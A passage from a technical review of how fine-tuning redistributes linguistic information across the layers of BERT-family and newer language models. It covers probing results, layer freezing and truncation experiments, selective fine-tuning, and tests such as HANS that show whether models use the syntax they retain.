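After fine-tuning, the centre was usually in an earlier layer. For dependencies, it moved from 6.52 to 6.40 in BERT, from 6.71 to 6.55 in ELECTRA, and from 6.11 to 5.77 in XLNet. These shifts look small because the centre is an average over all layers. A model with the same compression in every layer would have its centre at 6, so even a severe loss in the top few layers moves the centre by only a fraction of a layer.

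Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a similar ranking. On 5,000 sentences, XLNet's representations changed drastically, while those of BERT and ELECTRA changed mainly in the top layers. The same was true after fine-tuning on CoLA and SST-2.

The loss of dependency information, however, was more concentrated in the top layers in ELECTRA than in BERT. ELECTRA's compression fell by less than 2% in each of layers 1–6, while BERT's fell by 4% to 8% in each of layers 1–7 and by 12% at the top. Accuracy probes had shown hardly any loss in BERT's lower layers, so the drop in compression there may reflect information that is still present but takes more examples to learn.

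XLNet does much better when the models are compared by their best layers. Its highest compression for dependencies fell by 4%, less than BERT's (9%) or ELECTRA's (6%), and for the other four properties it rose slightly. This agrees with the small shortfall that Durrani and colleagues found in XLNet's best layer. XLNet's losses are severe but confined to particular layers. Vectors from the top of a fine-tuned XLNet will contain much less linguistic information than BERT's, though those from the middle may show little difference.

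### Possible explanations

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the pretraining task determines where linguistic information is located before fine-tuning. BERT and XLNet must recover the input tokens at the top, a task the researchers consider fairly superficial, so the last layers may lose some of the linguistic information built up in the middle layers. ELECTRA is pretrained to detect replaced tokens, which requires more knowledge of the context and could explain why its upper layers contain more linguistic information. In pretrained ELECTRA, compression for dependencies stayed above 15 from layer 7 to layer 11, while in XLNet it had fallen to 10.42 by layer 11.

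The pretraining task is a weaker explanation for what happens in fine-tuning. RoBERTa lost far more linguistic information than BERT, although both learned to predict masked words. BERT and ELECTRA learned different tasks, but their top layers lost similar proportions of most properties. RoBERTa's greater loss might be due to its longer training, its additional data or the missing next-sentence task, but comparing finished models that differ in all three can't show which.

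Durrani and colleagues emphasise redundancy, arguing that each of BERT's neurons helps represent many properties, so the information survives when some neurons change. They argue that XLNet relies on smaller and more separate groups of neurons. Earlier work on the pretrained models supports this for XLNet, as does the lower starting score of its lowest-ranked neurons, 91.2% against BERT's 94.9%. RoBERTa is harder to explain this way, because its lowest-ranked neurons started at 95.3%, slightly above BERT's, but fell to 60.4% after fine-tuning on SST-2. By this measure, RoBERTa's information was at least as redundant as BERT's before fine-tuning.

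Alternatively, fine-tuning may most change a layer that starts with little linguistic information. Fayyaz and colleagues explain XLNet this way, since its top layer had the lowest compression of the three models for every property and also lost the largest share of it. They add that ELECTRA's upper layers were already rich in linguistic information and so needed to change less. But ELECTRA's top layer lost a larger share of its compression than BERT's did for entities (20% against 13%) and at least as large a share for the other properties. Starting with more information therefore doesn't seem to reduce the share a layer loses, although it leaves more information after the loss.

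Both groups also used the same fine-tuning settings for every model. The same learning rate may change one model more than another, particularly when their vectors differ in length as much as those of BERT and XLNet. Some of what looks like a property of XLNet may therefore come from fine-tuning it with settings that suit BERT. Adjusting the learning rate until each model had changed by the same amount, or had learned the task equally well, would help to separate the two explanations.

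With so few models to compare, the best available explanation for XLNet is where the information was located before fine-tuning, but none of the three explanations accounts for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's difference from BERT matters most for generalising from BERT, because the two models have the same structure and nearly the same pretraining task.

### Linguistic information in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the closest thing to a broad comparison of newer models. It uses linear probes on 25 models to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Fine-tuning is not its main focus, but six of the models come in versions before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses). The table gives the probes' accuracy on English words at the top layer before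 and after this training.

| Model | Inflection (%) | Dictionary form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.2 → 96.7 | 74.9 → 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 95.7 | 78.1 → 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.0 → 91.4 | 59.9 → 65.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 96.5 → 96.1 | 76.3 → 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.8 → 96.0 | 72.8 → 75.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.3 → 95.4 | 77.2 → 78.9 |

Li and Subramani report accuracy at five depths. At each depth, the two versions of a model differed by less than two points on inflection, with nothing like the collapse in XLNet's upper layers.

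The test is easy, though, because an English word's inflection is often visible in its spelling. The probes were already right about 90% to 94% of the time at the embedding layer, which leaves little room for a loss to show. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the top layer scored only 1.7 points higher than the embeddings before instruction tuning and 0.4 points higher after it. The scores for dictionary forms are even weaker evidence, because probes did almost as well when the labels were random, which suggests that the probes had mostly memorised words.

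Instruction tuning also differs from the fine-tuning in the BERT studies. The model is still trained to predict the next word, which requires information that sentiment classification does not, such as whether a noun should be plural. The stability of these models may therefore depend more on the kind of training than on their size or design.

Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, tested for syntax more directly. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions and applied the structural probe to every layer. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In one version, they also gave the model access to parse trees through an extra module. This made the trees easier to recover, mainly in the lower and upper layers. In BERT, fine-tuning on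 parsing had a similar effect, but only from layer 5 upwards.

Training on the questions alone had mixed effects on how the models handled grammar. Qwen became slightly better at choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair (from 78.6% to 80.9%) but worse at judging single sentences from CoLA, where its score fell from 59.7 to 53.3 (100 is perfect). Llama hardly changed on either test. Both tests measure the models' answers, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* found that probe accuracy does not predict such answers, so these results are not a substitute for a probe.

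Another study concerns conversation. Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked at expressions such as "uh-huh" and "um", which are rare in written text. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on English and Japanese dialogues, then grouped the vectors of each expression into clusters. To measure how distinct the clusters were, they used the silhouette score. For a single vector, it is

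s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other vectors in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart.

The comparison covered three or four layers of each model. Before fine-tuning, the scores were generally higher in the shallower layers. Fine-tuning raised the scores in most of the layers tested and often reversed this order. In Llama 3, for example, the deeper layers improved. Deeper layers can evidently gain linguistic information when the training data make it useful.

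However, a high silhouette score doesn't show that the clusters correspond to different uses of "uh-huh", such as agreeing or merely showing attention. Wang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise an utterance's function in a conversation, such as asking a question or accepting a proposal. Their accuracy rose from 45.4% to 51.2% for Llama 3, but fell from 45.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3 and by less than a point for BERT and GPT-2.

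Newer encoders (models that, like BERT, read the whole text at once) have received even less attention. Li and Subramani included DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, but tested only the pretrained version. Its inflection scores resembled BERT's, but a word's dictionary form became much harder to recover in later layers. Accuracy fell from 91.4% at the embedding layer to 30.9% at the last layer, compared with a fall from 85.8% to 50.7% in BERT-base.

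### Studies that measure only task information

Several other recent studies report that fine-tuning adds task information to the upper layers. Any loss of linguistic information has to be measured separately, because a layer can gain both kinds, as BERT's upper layers did after fine-tuning on parsing. In XLNet, by contrast, the layers that improved most on MNLI were among those that lost the most linguistic information.

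Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next word of the answer directly from each layer of fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, and linked the large changes in later layers to the model's adaptation to the task. Li and colleagues compared how much each layer changes with how much it contributes to the answers. Neither study used linguistic labels for these analyses.

The distinction is harder to draw when the task is itself linguistic. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to transform sentences, for example from active to passive. They applied the model's output layer to the vectors from each of its 32 layers and measured the probability of the correct word. This probability was close to zero before layer 20 and rose sharply from layer 24. The rise indicates when the answer is ready for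 output, but the syntactic information needed to work it out could have been present much earlier.

Chen and colleagues also found that the vectors for different transformations were almost perfectly separable. But the prompts included a label for the required transformation, so the vectors could differ because of the label rather than the sentence's structure. Without the same measurements on the model before fine-tuning, it is also unclear how much of this separation fine-tuning produced.

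*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers (2025)* uses a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, to study BERT. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The paper concludes that layer 3 stays largely unchanged, while layer 12 specialises in the task and loses most of its general linguistic features. The finding about layer 3 fits the probing results, but the claim about layer 12 is too strong for BERT in general, because that layer still had 88% of its original compression for dependencies after fine-tuning on MNLI. A layer's most prominent features may well concern the task while a probe can still find the linguistic information among the weaker ones.

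*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module (2026)* tested Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on a multilingual benchmark for text representations. The best results came from layers about 70% of the way up in Qwen3 and about halfway up in the other two. BERT's best layer for dependencies, layer 8 of 12, is at a similar relative depth. But the benchmark measures how well the vectors serve practical tasks, and the paper tested only one snapshot of each model, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning would make those middle layers less useful.

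## Which layers must change and which can be reused

Fine-tuning changes every layer of BERT, but learning the task may not require all of these changes. To find out which are needed, researchers freeze or remove some layers and measure how well the model still learns the task. BERT can learn most sentence tasks with its lower layers frozen at their pretrained values, but it does much worse when those layers are removed.

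### Freezing from the bottom up

In partial freezing, the embeddings and the lowest k layers keep their pretrained weights, so they produce the same vectors as before. Merchant and colleagues froze BERT-base this way, increasing k one layer at a time. On MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly until they froze the last two layers too. On SQuAD, the score dropped once three or fewer layers could change, and on dependency parsing it dropped with even fewer layers frozen. The order of the tasks is the same as in the RSA results.

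*A Flexible Multi-Task Model for BERT Serving* (Wei, Qi and He, 2021) found a more gradual decline. The table shows the best score from five runs for different numbers of fine-tuned layers. CoLA's score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Layers fine-tuned | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 77.1 | 86.1 | 91.6 | 60.3 | 38.7 |
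| Top 2 | 80.8 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 63.5 | 40.0 |
| Top 4 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Top 6 | 84.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 71.1 | 53.1 |
| All 12 | 84.6 | 91.1 | 93.4 | 69.7 | 54.7 |

Fine-tuning only a few of BERT's layers gives most of the benefit of fine-tuning them all. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) report an MNLI accuracy of only 56.4% with all 12 layers frozen. With two layers free to change, accuracy was 3.8 points below that of full fine-tuning.

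RTE seems to benefit from freezing half the model, but its development set has only 277 examples, so the 1.4-point difference between the last two rows represents four answers. Choosing the best of five runs on the same examples makes such small differences even less reliable.

Lee, Tang and Lin conclude that fine-tuning a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of the full model's quality on every task except CoLA. That threshold is easier to reach on tasks with two labels, where guessing already gets about half the answers right. With nine layers frozen, accuracy on RTE fell from 67.6% to 62.3%, which is 92% of the original score but reduces the model's lead over guessing by about 30%.

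CoLA and parsing both depend on grammatical form, and both require changes in lower layers than MNLI does. Merchant and colleagues suggest that a parser needs additional layers to compute the tree, even though probes can already find much of the syntax in the pretrained model. The parser's need for changes in lower layers is more striking because its larger output classifier could have handled more of the task.

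These experiments always leave the upper layers free to change, so they can't show that only the upper layers could adapt the model to the task. If fine-tuning only layers 1–4 worked equally well, no particular layer would have to change. Freezing BERT from the top down would test this.

### Restoring layers after fine-tuning

Another way to test a layer's changes is to undo them after fine-tuning. Hao and colleagues did this with BERT-large by restoring groups of layers to their pre-trained weights. On MNLI, restoring the lowest eight layers changed accuracy from 86.5% to 86.7%, while restoring the highest eight reduced it to 32.9%, about the same as guessing among the three labels. The middle layers mattered more on MRPC, where restoring them reduced accuracy from 90.2% to 80.2%.

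Restoring layers to their pretrained weights after fine-tuning can exaggerate how much those layers needed to change, because the other layers have already adapted to the fine-tuned weights. Freezing layers during fine-tuning lets the others adapt to them. A large drop in performance after restoring layers shows that the fine-tuned layers depend on one another, but a model trained with some of them frozen might have found a different solution.

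Restoring the lower layers can do more harm in newer models. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored four layers at a time to their pretrained values in a 32-layer text-generating model fine-tuned on five datasets. On four of the datasets, restoring the lowest four layers reduced the score to between 3 and 22, while restoring any four in the middle left it between 53 and 60. On the fifth, restoring the top four did the most damage. Reusing lower layers may therefore be safe only in models like BERT, or only for the kinds of task on which researchers have tested it.

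### Shortening the model

Frozen layers still process the input using their pretrained weights. If BERT learns MNLI with ten layers frozen, this may be because the task is simple or because those ten layers already compute the features the task requires. To distinguish between these explanations, Merchant and colleagues also truncated the model by removing all the layers above a certain point, attaching the output layer there and fine-tuning everything that remained.

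Truncated models came close to full performance with three layers on MNLI and five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more. Merchant and colleagues conclude that most MNLI examples require only shallow processing.

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, report less favourable results for MNLI. They truncated BERT-base by removing its top layers before fine-tuning. With six layers left, accuracy on MNLI was 81.1%, compared with 84.0% for the full model. To stay within one point of the full model, BERT needed nine of its 12 layers on MNLI but only five on QQP.

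Three layers may therefore be enough to learn most of MNLI, but not to match the full model closely. The results still support the idea that a task can be learned with few layers even when fine-tuning the full model changes many.

### Removing layers from the bottom

Durrani and colleagues compared removing the top six layers with removing the bottom six, keeping the embeddings in both cases. They followed Sajjad and colleagues' procedure, so they fine-tuned the shortened models. The table gives the models' accuracy.

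| Model | Layers removed | MNLI (%) | QNLI (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 84.0 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| BERT | Top six | 81.2 | 87.6 | 90.3 |
| BERT | Bottom six | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa | None | 86.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| RoBERTa | Top six | 84.4 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| RoBERTa | Bottom six | 61.6 | 63.7 | 83.7 |
| XLNet | None | 86.0 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| XLNet | Top six | 83.5 | 88.0 | 92.2 |
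| XLNet | Bottom six | 68.1 | 83.0 | 87.5 |

Removing the bottom six layers was worse in every case, and by far the worst for RoBERTa on MNLI and QNLI. Based on their probing results, Durrani and colleagues argue that BERT can do without its lower layers more easily because it also keeps linguistic information in its upper ones, whereas fine-tuned RoBERTa keeps it mostly in the lower half.

However, the upper layers contain that information only because the lower layers computed much of it and passed it on. If the lower layers are removed, the upper layers must compute it from the embeddings, and probing the intact model can't show whether they can.

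The comparison is also confounded because removing the bottom six layers changes the input to the layers that remain. Layer 7 receives raw embeddings instead of the output of layer 6, and every layer above it receives unfamiliar input too. By contrast, removing the top six layers leaves the remaining layers with the kind of input they received in pretraining. The drop in accuracy from removing the bottom layers therefore combines the loss of what those layers do with the disruption to the remaining layers. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch for layers removed from the middle and hoped that fine-tuning would repair it. They found no benefit in training beyond three epochs.

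This effect seems to vary in size. Removing layers 6 and 7 from BERT creates a mismatch for layer 8, but it lowered scores by only 0.97 points on average, less than the 1.33 points lost by removing the top two layers. Neighbouring layers produce similar vectors because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. The embeddings differ much more from the output of layer 6. XLNet did far worse than BERT when its two middle layers were removed, so some of the differences between models in the table may reflect how well each handles unfamiliar input.

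A mismatch between layers can be very damaging even if no layer is missing. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled BERT's 12 pretrained layers before fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. On average, the model did little better than one whose layers started from random weights.

### Replacing layers with random weights

In their main experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept the layers in order but replaced the weights of some with random ones, then fine-tuned the whole model. This keeps the model's size constant, so a fall in accuracy can't come from having fewer layers. Random layers still disturb the input to later layers, but less than removing layers does, because each layer only adds to its input and the model can learn to ignore what the random ones add.

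With 5,000 training examples, the pretrained weights of the early layers were generally more useful than those of the later ones. For QNLI, almost all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers. Performance on SST-2 dropped most when the middle layers lost their pretrained weights, and for CoLA the benefit was spread more evenly across the layers.

When the training set was large, more of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers, perhaps because the model had enough examples to relearn what the middle and later layers do. With less data, the model depended more on the pretrained weights in the upper layers. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples may therefore have more reason to preserve those layers than one with 50,000.

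Probing accuracy predicted these results poorly. Tamkin and colleagues trained probes for each task on each layer of the pretrained model, and those on the first six layers performed close to chance on all three tasks. Yet keeping only those layers' pretrained weights and randomising the rest greatly improved the fine-tuned model. The early layers evidently compute features that later layers can use but that a simple classifier can't turn directly into an answer.

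### Reusing layers fine-tuned for another task

How useful fine-tuned layers are for a new task depends on the task they were first fine-tuned on. Zhou and Srikumar tested this with two ways of labelling a preposition's meaning, by function and by role. The function is roughly what the preposition expresses by itself, and the role is what it expresses in the situation described. In "she works at a bank", for example, the function of "at" is to mark a place, and its role is to show who employs her.

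They fine-tuned BERT-base on one task at a time, froze it, and trained a two-layer probe on the last layer to predict the function. They also measured how far each of the 40 function labels' clusters was from the nearest other cluster.

| Fine-tuning task | Accuracy on function (%) | Labels further from nearest neighbour | Labels closer | Average change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.75 | | | |
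| Preposition function | 89.58 | 40 | 0 | +5.29 |
| Preposition role | 88.53 | 27 | 13 | +1.02 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 83.24 | 0 | 40 | −1.68 |

Fine-tuning on roles slightly improved the prediction of prepositions' functions, while fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging reduced accuracy by 4.51 points. A tagger has to give all prepositions the same label, so training makes their representations more similar, which makes their functions harder to distinguish.

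The gain of 0.78 points from the related task is small, and four conditions are too few to establish that distance determines accuracy. The harm from tagging is clearer, since all 40 clusters moved closer to another cluster. But this doesn't show that tagging erased the information, because linear boundaries could still separate the labels. Zhou and Srikumar did no further fine-tuning on functions, which might have pushed the clusters apart again. They also probed only the last layer, where fine-tuning changes BERT most.

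Fine-tuning layers on several tasks together does not necessarily make them better for a new task than pretrained layers. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-based model on seven GLUE tasks, froze it and trained only an output layer for the eighth. The model scored 79.2% when SST-2 was the new task and 10.2 when it was CoLA. Lee, Tang and Lin's frozen pretrained BERT scored higher on both, with 84.9% and 29.4, although the comparison is imperfect because they trained a slightly larger output module.

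### Sharing frozen layers between tasks

Frozen pretrained layers avoid this interference because they are identical for every task, so several models can share one copy. Suppose a company needs BERT-base for ten tasks. The embeddings have about 23.8 million weights and each layer about 7.09 million, which makes 108.9 million per model, leaving aside the small output layers. If the models share the embeddings and the bottom eight layers, each task needs only its own top four:

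| | Ten separate models | Shared up to layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 10 × 23.8 = 238 million | 23.8 million |
| Layers 1–8 | 10 × 8 × 7.09 = 567 million | 8 × 7.09 = 57 million |
| Layers 9–12 | 10 × 4 × 7.09 = 284 million | 10 × 4 × 7.09 = 284 million |
| Total | About 1.09 billion | About 364 million |

Sharing saves two-thirds of the weights. It also saves computation if the company wants all ten results for the same text, because the shared layers process the text only once. The text then passes through 8 + 10 × 4 = 48 layers instead of 120.

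In Wei and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning only the top four layers gave an average score of 80.7 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 82.8 for full fine-tuning. Scores were lower by 6.1 points on CoLA and 3.9 on MRPC, but by no more than 1.4 on each of the other six tasks.

A better compromise is to choose the number of task-specific layers separately for each task. When Wei and colleagues did this, the combined model had 67 layers for eight tasks instead of 96, and its average score was 83.2. This score appears to be an improvement over full fine-tuning, but the difference may come from choosing the best settings on the same data they used for the scores. They then compressed the task-specific layers, which reduced the total to 33 and the average score to 82.5.

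This design lets a developer update one task without affecting the others. Adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, also let tasks share most of their weights. But an adapter in a lower layer changes the vectors that every later layer receives, so each task needs its own pass through the model. Sharing the bottom layers also has drawbacks, because finding the right number of layers took about ten times as much training and responses become slower as the number of tasks grows.

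### When full fine-tuning distorts useful features

Changing fewer layers can also make a model more accurate on data that differ from its training set. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image models with training only a new linear output layer on the frozen model. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images of the same kind as the training data (85.1% against 82.9%). On ten datasets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches, the frozen model was more accurate on average (66.2% against 59.3%).

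Suppose, for example, that a model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained weights, both equal to 1, and v is the weight of a new output layer. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is 0 in every training example.

- **Frozen model:** Training changes only v, which reaches 2. The answer is then correct for all inputs, including those where x₂ is not 0.
- **Full fine-tuning from v = 0:** Training changes v and b₁ until their product is 2. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always 0. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, so v ends at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model then gives 1.25 instead of 2.

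Full fine-tuning changes the features that the training data use and leaves the others as they were, and the output layer suits only the changed ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove for a class of two-layer linear models that the problem persists throughout training, so stopping early does not solve it. In one of their image models, the features changed modestly more for images like the training data than for images from a shifted distribution (0.0188 against 0.0167). BERT's representations also change more on in-domain input.

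They propose training the output layer on the frozen model first, then fine-tuning everything. In the example, v would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so there would be no error to correct and b₁ would not change. On the image datasets, this raised average accuracy to 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone.

A completely frozen BERT is unlikely to show the same advantage because it does so poorly on tasks like MNLI. The theory assumes that the pretrained features are already good enough for a linear output layer, which was true of the frozen image models. The two-step method seems more promising for BERT, but these experiments did not test it on text. Full fine-tuning still beat the frozen model on two of the ten image datasets, where the shift was small.

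### Choosing layers to suit the change

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned one block of layers at a time in image models that had already learned a related task. The best block depended on how the new data differed:

- **Changed input:** When the images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, tuning the first block worked best.
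- **Changed examples within a category:** When a category such as "vegetables" contained different vegetables from before, a middle block worked best.
- **Changed labels:** When the images stayed the same but the correct labels changed, the last layer worked best.

In each case, the best single block outperformed full fine-tuning. On corrupted images, tuning only the first block was almost 3% more accurate on average. The researchers used small datasets to adapt the models, and the advantage shrank as they added examples. Freezing a layer preserves what the model has already learned, but this matters less when there is enough data to relearn it.

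By analogy with image models, a BERT classifier might need changes in its lower layers to handle misspelt text, but only in its top layers to handle new label definitions. This is a guess, because BERT's lower layers serve a different function from those of an image model.

Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, tried to choose BERT's layers automatically. They used 100 examples to estimate the Fisher information of each weight θ, which is the average of

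(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ)²,

where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to label y for input x. A high value means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the prediction. They combined the values for each layer and fine-tuned up to five layers with the highest scores. The ranking of the layers hardly changed during training, so a developer could choose them in advance.

On almost all the tasks, the results were within 5 points of full fine-tuning, and sometimes better. The method did less well on RTE and two other small reasoning tasks. But it is unclear how much the Fisher score contributes, because simply tuning the top five layers also works well. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, tuning those layers came within 1.2 points of full fine-tuning, or exceeded it, on seven of eight tasks, and fell 3.4 points short on the eighth, CoLA.

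### Selective tuning in newer models

Recent work on text-generating models also finds that tuning a few layers can be enough, though not always the same layers. *AdaGradSelect* (2025) chose layers by the size of their gradients. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, updating 2 of the 25 blocks in Qwen2.5 0.5B gave results comparable to full fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues found that the final layers change most in fine-tuning, but got better results by tuning a block in the middle. In their best case, this improved OLMo 2 7B's performance on GSM8K by 10.2% over standard LoRA. Like the results of *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), this suggests that the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to tune.

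When the goal was to make models answer in the intended language, *LinguaMap* (2026) found that tuning only the last layer of Bloom 7.1B and the last two of Qwen3 32B worked best. This task is similar to the changed-label case in images, since the model may already have the content and only need to express it differently.

In *LLaMAX2* (2025), tuning the bottom four and top fifteen layers together gave the best translation results. Also tuning the sixteenth layer from the top made the results worse.

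Preference alignment, which trains a model to produce responses people prefer, provides the clearest contrast with BERT. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) froze either the lower or the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning the top layers brought little improvement, while tuning the bottom ones helped substantially. Most BERT studies freeze layers from the bottom up, which would not have revealed this difference.

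These studies differ in model, training method and task, so the task alone may not explain why they favour different layers. Even for mathematics, AdaGradSelect used different models from Zhao and colleagues and chose layers differently. Tuning equally large blocks of layers at every depth of one model, on all of these tasks, would show how much the best choice of layers depends on the task.

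## Whether the fine-tuned model uses the information it retains

A model can learn a task without using all the linguistic information in its layers. BERT seems to do this after fine-tuning on MNLI. Most of its syntactic information can still be decoded, but the model often relies on the words that the two sentences share. The probes that Merchant and colleagues used can't show whether the remaining syntactic information affects the model's predictions, because they don't involve altering the model or examining its answers.

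### Sentence pairs that expose a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for models trained on MNLI. One of its pairs is "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The sentences contain the same words, but the first doesn't imply the second. A model that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that it does, while one that identifies who called whom will get the pair right. BERT's accuracy was 84% on MNLI but 0% on pairs of this kind.

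HANS contains 30,000 pairs built from templates and targets three related shortcuts. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Shortcut: predict "implies" if the second sentence is ... | Pair on which it fails | Accuracy where it works (%) | Accuracy where it fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
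| An unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| A complete phrase or clause of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

The pairs are not unreasonably hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, and the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

Training on MNLI rarely penalizes these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the shared-words shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, so a model could classify them correctly with another shortcut based on negation.

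On HANS, BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where a model relying only on shared words would score 0%. Syntax therefore influences its answers, though less than it should.

### Missing syntax or unused syntax

BERT could fail HANS because it lacks the necessary syntactic information or because it has the information and doesn't use it. McCoy and colleagues favour the second explanation, since the pretrained model is good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

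In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations by adding a few examples to MNLI. They swapped the subject and object of MNLI sentences and labelled each original as not implying the swapped version. If BERT already had the syntax, a few such examples should get it to use that syntax, and the benefit should extend to other constructions. If it didn't, it would need many examples of each construction.

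With 1,215 added examples, less than half a percent of the training set, accuracy on the pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73%. The starting figure is higher than in the table above because it comes from 100 other fine-tuning runs. Accuracy on MNLI did not change. On HANS's own subject-object swaps, accuracy was 53% with 101 added examples and 100% with 405.

Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added examples did not contain, rising from 41% to 89% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words did not help, so the improvement depended on meaningful changes in word order.

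Passive sentences were an exception. Accuracy on them reached only 13%, and adding passive examples helped even less. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may represent passives poorly, while for most of the other constructions it represents the syntax but doesn't learn from MNLI to use it.

This is good evidence about the pretrained model, because every run started from it, but weaker evidence about a model already fine-tuned on MNLI alone, which might have lost some of that syntactic information. For that model, the argument depends on combining the HANS and probing results.

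### Why a probe cannot settle the question

Suppose a vector contains two numbers. The first, x₁, is the share of words that two sentences have in common, and the second, x₂, is 1 if they have the same subject and −1 if they don't. The rest of the model computes a score for "implies" as

s = 3x₁ + 0·x₂.

A probe trained on these vectors can predict x₂ perfectly, but the model doesn't use x₂, because changing it has no effect on s. A probe's success shows that the vectors vary with a property, but the model uses that property only if its output varies with the part of the vector that encodes it.

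The usual MNLI classifier takes only the layer-12 [CLS] vector as input, so any syntax that a probe finds in the other layer-12 vectors can't affect the answer. Syntax in the word vectors at layer 11 and below could affect it, because later layers can pass information from those vectors to [CLS].

### Properties that are useless for the task

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) selected about 70,000 MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help a model choose between the labels. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs, then probed both sets for tense. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject, and then of the object.

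The table gives the probes' accuracy on one of the models, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied in training (%) | Constant in training (%) | Constant, without pretrained word vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.8 |

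Probes could decode the properties almost as well when they were useless as when they might have helped. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. Even without those vectors, the probes did better than chance, and their accuracy again depended little on whether the property had varied in training.

A constant property is an unusual case, since the model never has to separate it from anything else. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also trained models on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in half the strings, chosen at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect in models with smaller vectors, which have less room for irrelevant information.

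The main objection is that none of these models is a transformer, so the figures don't carry over to BERT. The sentences were also selected imperfectly, because the automatic tense labels matched the established ones only 89% of the time. Neither problem affects the general point that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy even when that property is useless for the task. If anything, BERT should retain more unused information than these models, because it starts fine-tuning with 12 pretrained layers rather than just pretrained word vectors.

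### Removing a property from the vectors

Amnesic probing tests use by removing a property and checking whether the model's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to word prediction in pretrained BERT-base:

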